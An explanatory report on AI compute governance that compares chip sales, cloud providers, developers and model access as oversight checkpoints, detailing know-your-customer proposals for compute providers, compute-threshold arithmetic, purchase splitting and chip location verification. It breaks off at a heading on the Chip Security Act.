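# Cloud providers as the checkpoint for AI oversight, compared with chips, developers and model access

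## Where a government could check on AI development

Advanced AI models come out of a long supply chain. A few companies design and make specialized chips. Cloud providers install those chips in data centers and rent them out, AI developers use the rented machines to build models, and customers reach the finished models over the internet. A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, or to stop some of them, can make any of these points a checkpoint, where a regulated party must identify, report or refuse someone. The main candidates are chip sales, cloud providers, AI developers and access to finished models.

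Much of the debate concerns compute, the computing power used to train AI models (fit them to large amounts of data) and to run them afterwards. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of a chip or a data center is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. People easily confuse the two, and rules use both. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters of chips that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The 10²⁶ figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

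### From chip to user

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, is a convenient example because most of the companies behind it are publicly known. OpenAI trained it at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, using Nvidia chips and Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia knows how many chips of each type it has sold and who the first buyers were, and TSMC knows whose designs it manufactures. Either company can refuse a customer, but neither can ordinarily see what the chips compute once they have left.

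The first buyer of a chip may be a company that assembles chips into servers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI hardware. In that case it is the assembler that knows where the finished servers go and can refuse to ship them.

Crusoe, a data-center developer, built the buildings that house the racks at Abilene. Crusoe was to operate the facility and Oracle was to lease it for 15 years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*. A landlord like Crusoe knows who its tenant is and how much power the tenant uses. It also chooses its tenants. When OpenAI declined an expansion at the site, Crusoe took on Microsoft instead, Fortune (2026) reported. But once a long lease is in force, the landlord has little day-to-day say, and it doesn't need to know what runs on the tenant's machines.

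Oracle is the compute provider for the Abilene supercomputer, meaning the company that lets others use its AI chips. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Compute providers usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw computing capacity and run their own software on it.

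Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, reviewed cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed several providers to learn what they already record. Providers hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which they log in. A determined customer can fake much of this, but the billing record of which hardware they used and for how many hours is far harder to fake. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some monitor how hard each chip is working. These data probably let them tell large-scale training from other work, since a training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the outside internet. Providers do not normally see the customer's code or training data, because the service is built to keep those private.

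A cloud provider such as Oracle can tell that a customer such as OpenAI is running something very large, and roughly how large, without knowing what the model can do. It can also cut the customer off at any time, since it controls the machines. Most proposals would require cloud providers to verify who a customer is and who owns it, both before and during service. This is called know-your-customer (KYC), and banks have long had to do it.

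As the developer, OpenAI knows about the data, algorithms and safety test results, which Oracle does not. It can decline to train a model, release it, or serve a particular customer. However, a regulator has to rely on what OpenAI reports about itself, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

Other companies' software reaches the finished model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to a model on someone else's machines. Whoever runs the API holds the account details, can log the requests and can close the account. That may be a cloud provider instead of the developer, since the large clouds offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own APIs. Users know what they want the answers for, but if the user is a company with an app, the developer and the cloud provider may not be able to see who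 uses the app. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so people can use one without going through another company.

The chain is simpler at Abilene than in much of the industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map the relationships among about 9,700 organizations, and it describes the result as a network because one firm often holds several roles. Google designs chips, rents out compute and trains its own models, so a check at the provider would mean Google checking itself. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and count internal use as provision, so that a firm cannot escape a rule by not calling itself a customer. Compute can also pass through more than one provider. Microsoft rents some compute from smaller clouds and rents it on to its own customers, so the company that holds the chips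 may know only that Microsoft is renting them.

### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues start from the three technical inputs to AI: compute, data and algorithms. Compute clearly matters for the most capable models. The amount used in notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and performance on the training task improves predictably as compute increases. But their main claim is that compute is the input a government can feasibly control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms make it.

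AI data centers are detectable because they are so large. A large AI cluster used to draw dozens of megawatts. By November 2026, the computing equipment at Abilene drew about 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an estimate based on satellite and drone images, company statements and regulatory filings. Cooling equipment usually gives a data center away because it is hard to hide from satellites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. Someone could still put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, but it would cost more.

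Compute is excludable because chips are physical. Two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time, and whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. By contrast, any number of people can copy and use a published algorithm at once, and withdrawing the original does not stop them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Anyone with access can count the chips, whose speed, memory and connections have published specifications. Epoch AI puts Abilene at the equivalent of about 1,019,000 Nvidia H100s, older chips commonly used as a yardstick, with a peak of roughly 2 × 10²¹ low-precision operations per second. At that rate, the site would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, but the calculation gives an idea of how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated.

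The supply of AI chips has become less concentrated since 2024, though TSMC and ASML still hold their positions. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, at over 90%. According to Epoch AI, five chip makers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) now account for the vast majority of AI compute. Ownership of compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that five hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

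Sastry and colleagues rate each input and the resulting trained model on all four properties, based on their judgment rather than measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

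The advantage can shrink as better algorithms and chips lower the cost of any given capability, and some risky models may never need much compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model trained with so little compute would also cover many harmless ones.

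### What the argument leaves open

If the argument is right, it gives governments a reason to check compute before data or algorithms. However, a chip passes through several hands, and the four properties are not equally strong at every stage. Supply is most concentrated at the factory, but a check there would not show how the chips are used. Satellite images show only a building and its probable capacity. A register of chip owners would list Oracle at the Abilene data center but not OpenAI, which uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so a large stock of chips is weak evidence of a large training run.

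Excludability, the ability to deny someone access, also differs along the chain. A chip seller can refuse only at the point of sale, and the refusal blocks every use of the chip, including harmless ones. A compute provider can refuse one customer while serving the rest, and can reverse the decision later. Heim and colleagues therefore regard providers as a more precise instrument than export controls on chips. However, providers can only exclude those who rent from them, not a company or state with enough chips of its own.

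Later proposals for international agreements combine several of these checkpoints. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes limits built into the hardware, such as a cap on operations, from tracing, which includes a chip registry and checks on compute buyers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could rule out secret and dangerous development only by accounting for nearly all AI chips and verifying that those chips were being used for something else.

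Checks on compute do not remove the need for checks at later stages. Sastry and colleagues expect any serious regime to regulate the use of models too. They doubt that regulating use would be enough by itself, because a single copy of a model runs on comparatively little hardware, and stolen or publicly released copies can end up where no regulator will find them.

### Five tests and three aims

Comparing the checkpoints means putting the same questions to each.

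- What can the check detect? This depends on the records that the regulated party holds or could reasonably obtain. Oracle's records can reveal a large training run but not whether OpenAI tested the model for dangerous abilities.
- Whom can it exclude? Some parties can refuse a named customer, some can refuse only a whole shipment, and some can report but have nothing to withhold.
- When does it act? A refusal to sell chips comes months or years before any training. A provider can act before or during a run. Closing an API account comes after the model exists.
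- Whom does it reach? Ownership matters here, and so does territory, since a state can most easily impose its rules on data centers within its borders. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of six large cloud companies in October 2023 and found data centers in 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. Most countries had none.
- How many parties must comply? A duty on three companies is easier to supervise than a duty on three hundred, and a customer whom one company refuses will look for another that does not ask.

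The best place to check on AI development depends on the government's aim. One possible aim is to know who is building large models and how large those models are. Cloud providers and developers are the better places to check for this, because they are closest to the training run. The information is useful even if it is incomplete, since a regulator that learns of nine out of ten large projects still knows a good deal.

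Another purpose is denial, which means keeping compute from particular countries or firms. It is the restrictive side of what Sastry and colleagues call allocation. A single gap can defeat it, and who ultimately owns the customer matters more than anything about the model. Denial began with chip exports, but a company that cannot buy chips may still get remote access to chips in a distant data center. The US Commerce Department moved against this in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (US government documents of late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".) The rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide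 significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Whether a chip exporter needs a license therefore depends on the cloud company's customers.

It is harder to decide who should enforce safety rules. Suppose a law requires certain tests before training goes past some point. The developer knows whether it ran them, but has the most to lose by admitting that it did not. The cloud provider could stop the training run, but Heim and colleagues think it cannot check such details without looking at the customer's code or data. They suggest that the provider could instead withhold compute until the developer proves it has notified the government. Someone else would still have to judge whether the developer had met the testing requirement.

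## How customer verification at a compute provider works

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify their customers, under rules modeled on those for banks. The requirement would cover only customers who use enough compute to train the most capable models. At the time, US cloud companies could rent out advanced AI chips without verifying who the customer was.

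Suppose a company asks a cloud provider for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Few cloud customers need nearly that much computing power, which is enough to train a large model.

### From order to refusal

The provider would first establish which company is asking. Egan and Heim's requirements include proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, and the names of the directors, senior managers and board members. The provider would also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it. For each owner, it would record any aliases, nationality, date and place of birth, home address and a government identification number. Most companies should have this ready, because their banks ask for it too.

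Next, the provider would check the answers against company registries in the US and abroad, and against government lists such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain US goods. A listed company is unlikely to order under its own name, so Egan and Heim also want the government to define "high-risk" profiles for providers to report. Such a profile could include an owner based in a country of concern, a director who works at a research institution there, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models take. None of these proves wrongdoing, and under the proposal providers would mostly report such customers rather than refuse them, though a customer that cannot explain where its money comes from might lose access.

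The customer would also state in general terms what it wants the chips for and whether it will rent any of them to others. The provider cannot easily verify these statements, but it can notice when the customer's use does not match them, for instance when a customer that said it would run a finished model appears to be training a new one.

From then on, the provider tracks how much compute the customer uses. It already has the figures, because cloud companies charge for chips by the hour. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the compute threshold. The provider would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check. They expect this to be rare. An order for thousands of chips normally goes through a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance. They also expect most customers either to stay far below the threshold or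 to pass it by a wide margin.

Other laws, not verification itself, determine whom the provider should refuse. Egan and Heim recommend changing the export rules so that a provider needs a license to supply above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. If safety practices became mandatory, the provider could also ask for confirmation that a customer follows them before granting access. A new unit in the Commerce Department would supervise the providers. It could order them to pause or end service to a customer, and it could fine providers that deliberately ignored the rules.

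### Rented chips and exported chips

Egan and Heim mainly argue that a government keeps more control over a rented chip than over an exported one. Once a chip leaves the country, the US government cannot recall it or control what the buyer does with it. A few chips pose little risk, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster, so export officials have to judge each sale by what the buyer might eventually do.

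A provider that rents out chips can measure each customer's use and stop it at any stage. A government could let a Chinese university rent a few chips for a small project but refuse it 10,000. For this reason, Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on cloud access from China. They think a ban would send Chinese customers to other suppliers or to Chinese hardware, and the US would lose the business and could no longer see what those customers were doing.

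The argument is convincing about future use. However, cutting off a customer does not undo training already done, and a customer that has copied the trained parameters to its own machines still has the model. Shutting off access is therefore most useful if the provider recognizes the problem during the run, which in the example leaves at most 90 days.

The argument also holds only if few providers skip the checks. A customer whom US companies turn away could go to a provider in a country without such rules. Egan and Heim therefore propose international agreement, starting with countries that have many data centers. They want a counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. They see threatening to withhold US chips as a last resort for enforcing such standards.

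### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues divide the provider's work into four roles. As a securer, the provider protects the data center and the customers' models from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used which machines, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and compares what they say they are doing with the records. As an enforcer, it limits or ends service.

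They want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of government intelligence that its own checks could not have produced. Or it might find a violation and report it to a regulator instead of acting on it.

The four roles are not equally practical. Providers already keep records and close accounts every day. Their security is decent against opportunistic attackers but not against hackers with a state behind them, according to Heim and colleagues. Verification is the hardest to assess because it depends on the kind of data:

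| Data | What it helps to show | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, login addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records: type of chip, hours of use | Compute used, likely type of work | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Compute used, type of work | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
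| How busy each chip and its memory are | Compute used, type of work | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | Details of the model and its training | No | Not applicable |

The type of work matters because most proposals concern training, and a customer may use the same chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users. The simplest way to tell is from the order, since a customer who wants tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them is probably planning to train. Once the chips are in use, a training run also has a steadier load and less outside traffic than inference, because a model that serves the public constantly exchanges data with its users.

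The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. But researchers in this field have mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work would vary more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a month and five were frontier training runs, wrongly flagging 5% of the rest would produce about 50 false alarms.

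Heim and colleagues would reduce the false alarms by examining only hardware on which someone could efficiently train a frontier model. The provider would ask the customer what it was running, check the answer with software, and have staff follow up on unclear cases. This seems workable for a few dozen customers. However, training and inference may have become harder to tell apart from the outside since 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so a good part of the training consists of inference.

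Even with perfect classification, a provider could confirm only that a customer trained something large and used about as much compute as it reported. The provider still would not see the training data or any safety evaluations.

### Counting the operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers have commonly used for training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so they reach only a fraction of their peak speed. With a utilization of 40%, the order for 10,000 chips comes to

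10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long because it bills for them. It has to assume a utilization rate unless it measures one, for example with the counters built into the chips. Without a measurement, it can calculate a ceiling by assuming that every chip ran at full speed the whole time, which gives about 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

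The estimate also depends on which peak speed the provider uses. In an 8-bit format, an H100 is about twice as fast, and the ceiling rises to roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, which implies a slower chip. At that speed, the order would produce 2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁵. A legal threshold would have to specify how to do the calculation, or two honest providers could report different totals for the same customer.

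On any of these assumptions about speed, a run at 40% utilization falls between the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The revoked US order set its threshold at 10²⁶. If the run uses the estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the customer would pass the EU threshold on day 29, after warnings on days 15 and 24. Passing the US threshold would take about 290 days, so the customer's 90-day order would not trigger even the first warning for that threshold.

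These totals cover everything the customer did with the chips, not just the training of one model. Egan and Heim note that developers also run many experiments, so a project's total use could be two to four times that of the final training run. If the whole order went into one project, training the finished model might account for only 0.8 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A count of chip-hours will therefore flag some customers whose models are below the threshold. This is tolerable if those customers face only an identity check, but less so if they face an expensive set of safety tests.

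### Thresholds wear out

A fixed compute threshold covers different models each year, because more developers cross it as training runs grow, while better algorithms let equally capable models be trained with too little compute to reach it. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

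Egan and Heim anticipated both effects. They suggested setting the initial threshold at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. The government could lower it as training became more efficient, or raise it if society got better at handling the risks. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought a threshold of 10²⁶ would mostly exclude existing systems but include the next generation.

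By late 2026 that expectation had partly failed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule covering only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the models it was meant to catch. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high. This is a reason to use providers' records, since outsiders evidently find training compute hard to estimate.

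Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would catch the example order, but it would also include more customers and probably more borderline cases. Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough investigation only for the largest. A badly chosen threshold would then do less damage, because the provider would at least know who each customer was.

### The US proposal of January 2024

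The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a customer verification rule for cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule began as a measure against foreign hackers, who rent US servers for an attack and move on before investigators can trace them. President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, and President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report large training runs.

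Under the proposal, every US company offering IaaS would need a written program for identifying its customers. Providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they logged in from. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim. Providers could choose their own methods, as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew who each customer was. They would also have to specify in their programs when they would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. They would keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

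This proposal goes much further than Egan and Heim's main one in that its identity checks have no compute threshold. Providers would have to check even a foreigner who rented one small server or took a free trial. But it is narrower in its treatment of US customers, because once a provider had established that a customer and all its owners were American, the remaining duties would not apply. It also leaves out the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want checks on US developers of frontier models as well, since risky models can come from them too.

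Providers would have to report any transaction in which a foreign customer did or could train a large model that might assist cyberattacks. The text sets no threshold for the number of computing operations, because the department planned to publish the technical criteria separately and update them. A provider would have to report if it knew of such a transaction or had good reason to suspect one. For example, a US cloud company that invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in cloud credits would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe the credits would pay for a covered training run. A project that started small would become reportable if it grew large enough.

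The report would contain little beyond the customer's details and the fact that the training run existed, and it would not stop the run. The department could ban or restrict accounts connected with malicious cyber activity, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The range is wide because the bureau knew of about 25 main providers but did not know how many of 1,812 telecommunications resellers also resold cloud services. It estimated the annualized cost at about $270,000 to $172 million, which is too uncertain to support much of an argument either way.

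The rule appears never to have taken effect. In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, listed it as proposed and not enacted. As of April 2026, the last event on the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, was the close of public comments two years earlier.

The proposed rule has lost part of its legal basis. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, which was the source of the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. The 2021 order on identity checks rests on a national emergency that the president extended for another year from April 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The department could therefore still finalize the identity checks, but it would presumably need a new order for the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November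 2026 rule on remote access is separate and works through chip licenses.

### Customers who split their purchases

A customer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing its purchases. US banks have faced the same problem. They have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by spreading their money over several accounts or days. This is called structuring, and Congress eventually made it a crime in itself.

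The banking rules also show that compliance depends on enforcement. Between 1972 and 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports increased sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid them. Compute providers and their customers might well behave the same way. If so, a new rule would achieve little before the first serious fine, and afterwards more customers would split their purchases to avoid being reported.

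Splitting compute is harder than splitting cash, however, because the chips training a large model have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips are therefore less useful for training one than a single cluster of 10,000, whereas ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000. This is probably the best reason to expect less structuring in compute than in banking, but it could weaken if developers learned to train efficiently across distant sites.

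Customers could still split their work across accounts or providers. Proponents point out that providers already look for customers who open several accounts to get around their terms of service. A customer who did part of a training run with one provider and continued it with another could keep the total at each below the threshold, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record computing speed as well as total computation. In the example, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would stand out even if the customer left after three weeks.

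A customer's use of several providers is harder to detect because no single provider sees all of it. To find it, providers would have to compare customers, and US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or a change in the law, and note that antitrust authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Two companies can also use cryptographic methods to find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

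Matching customers works only if the same customer is recognizable in both places, which requires identifying the owners behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule would help by requiring companies, from January 2024, to disclose their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which makes the rule much less useful. Providers would have to do more to identify owners themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting a practice that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer and its owners.

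A bank could not do this for every customer, and US financial companies already spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime. Compute providers would have an easier task because few customers rent thousands of chips. But a determined government could probably deceive a cloud provider some of the time by using a respectable company as a front. Egan and Heim propose adding government investigations and spot checks for such cases.

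### Confidential computing

Some cloud companies offer services designed to keep a customer's data hidden even from the provider. Modern chips, including the H100, support this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides the customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine. At first sight, this seems to rule out any check by the provider.

The checks that Egan and Heim propose still work, because they don't rely on seeing the data. The provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, so the calculation of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be the same. But the provider might lose some of the more detailed measurements inside the machines, which would make it harder to tell training from inference.

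Heim and colleagues think the same technology could eventually allow more thorough checks. A trusted execution environment can produce a signed statement about what ran inside it. In principle, such statements could fill the largest gap in what providers can verify by letting a developer prove to a provider or regulator, without handing over the model, that it had run a particular safety evaluation or had not used a certain dataset.

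But as of 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial conditions, and one proposed way to verify training data required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier. Proof that an evaluation took place would also not show that the evaluation was any good. For now, confidential computing is better seen as a reason to base rules on identity and chip-hours than as a way to check safety.

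### Developers with their own data centers

The procedure depends on the provider and the customer being different companies. When a developer trains on its own chips, no outside company bills it or can refuse it service. The 2024 proposal would not have covered such a developer because it applied to accounts, which it defined as formal business relationships for providing cloud services to someone.

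Egan and Heim were aware of this. They suggested that large technology companies keep the same records on their internal use as they would on a customer's, though they thought this would probably need a new executive order and left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues count internal use as provision, which settles the legal definition but does not provide an independent party to observe that use.

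Biden's 2023 order applied to these companies in a different way, through a reporting threshold for clusters. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in the 16-bit format, ten times as many as in the example. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that this was too high to include every cluster capable of frontier training. An owner of 10,000 H100s could have reached 10²⁶ operations in under ten months without having to report the cluster. The order relied on the developer to report the training run itself.

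Customer verification is more useful for overseeing developers that rent compute than those that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a check at the provider could cover a large part of what they do. Google and Meta have their own data centers, so a regulator would learn very little from the same check that it could not learn by asking them. Verification would cover less if more developers built their own data centers, and strict rules for renters would give the richest ones another reason to build.

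A regulator could still demand the internal equivalent of billing records, such as records of which team had which chips and how much power the chips drew. A company would find these harder to invent than a statement about a single training run. But the regulator would need its own inspectors, or figures from a third party, to know whether the records were complete.

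## How chip tracking works and what it cannot see

When a company trains models on its own chips, no cloud provider can identify it, but a government can still ask where the chips are. Chip tracking means keeping a record of where chips go after they are sold. Its main purpose is to detect diversion, which occurs when a controlled chip goes to a buyer or country that its export license does not cover.

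Suppose a US exporter ships 10,000 Nvidia H100s to a data center in Johor, Malaysia. A year later, the US government could check whether the chips are still there by looking at the sales records, sending someone to count them, or sending each chip an electronic message that triggers an automatic reply.

### Licenses and sales records

When a sale needs an export license, the exporter tells the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it is selling, who is buying and where the chips will go. BIS can refuse the license or attach conditions. Even if a sale needs no license, the exporter has invoices and shipping records. These records cost little to collect and give the government a list of chips to look for later.

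However, if the buyer in Johor resells 2,000 of the chips, the exporter's records stay the same. Chips may also be sold several times before they reach a data center, and each seller may know only its own customer.

Sometimes the people who know where the chips went are the ones diverting them. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the charges are true, someone near the top of a company that should know where its servers go helped hide their destination.

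### Counting chips on site

An inspector can visit the data center and look for a random sample of the serial numbers on the list, rather than all 10,000. If 5% of the chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only ten chips were missing, the chance would be about 6%. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal a large diversion, which matters most for training large models.

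The calculation assumes that the operator cannot prepare for the visit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the main US bill on chip tracking because it mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require random ones. Rehman argues that, with enough warning, an operator could move incriminating objects off-site before the auditors arrive. An operator with missing chips would instead need time to bring in substitutes. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, and the bill's wording would presumably allow the Commerce Department to order surprise visits.

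A count also goes out of date quickly. With yearly visits, a chip could be gone for almost a year before anyone noticed. Frequent visits to every foreign data center would take many inspectors, and BIS already cannot keep up with smuggling, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

### Timing a message to the chip

Location verification can be automatic because signals have a maximum speed. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign the number, then sends back the signed number. The server then checks the signature and how long the reply took.

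Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

10 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km.

This area includes Johor but no part of China. Even the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

The chip is usually much closer than the calculated limit, because cables take indirect routes and both the network equipment and the chip need time to respond. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To make a chip in China look as if it were in Johor, an operator would have to speed up the signal, which is much harder than slowing it down. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, faster than light in fiber, so a cautious regulator would treat a 10-millisecond round trip as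 a limit of 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

The server's location affects what a fast reply can rule out. Shanghai is about 700 km from Taipei, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would not rule out Shanghai. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would leave some doubt about whether the chip is in China. Using several servers narrows the possible locations, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

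The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer, and the key shows which chip is answering. But the test locates only the key, so if someone extracted it and copied it to another device in Johor, that device could answer while the chip was in China. How well the chip protects its key probably matters more than a few milliseconds of timing precision.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, since a training cluster can work without an outside connection. The server then detects that the chip has stopped responding, but not where it went. Honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break down or sit in a warehouse. If 1% of the chips in Johor were out of service on an ordinary day, 100 would fail to respond. The regulator would have to allow time for repairs and then send someone to check. The timed messages would give inspectors a much better idea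 of where to go, but would not replace them.

### How much smuggling there is

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. The company says it did not knowingly sell to anyone who diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

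Estimates of chip smuggling are large but rough. FDD Action cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia chips that US companies may not sell to China. In March 2026, in what appears to be the Super Micro case, the Justice Department accused three people of plotting to send China AI chips worth $2.5 billion, according to a June 2026 news article, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

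If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $1 billion would pay for 25,000 chips, two and a half times the shipment to Johor. That many H100s in one data center, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days.

Adding these figures together or multiplying the quarterly figure by four would be a mistake. The $1 billion is a press estimate for one period, and the $2.5 billion is an allegation about a conspiracy, so some of those chips may not have reached China. The two figures may also overlap, and neither includes undetected smuggling. They are good evidence that smugglers can supply enough chips for a large training run, but they don't reliably show what share of China's compute is smuggled.

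The incentive to smuggle US chips may grow. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027.

### The Chip Security Act

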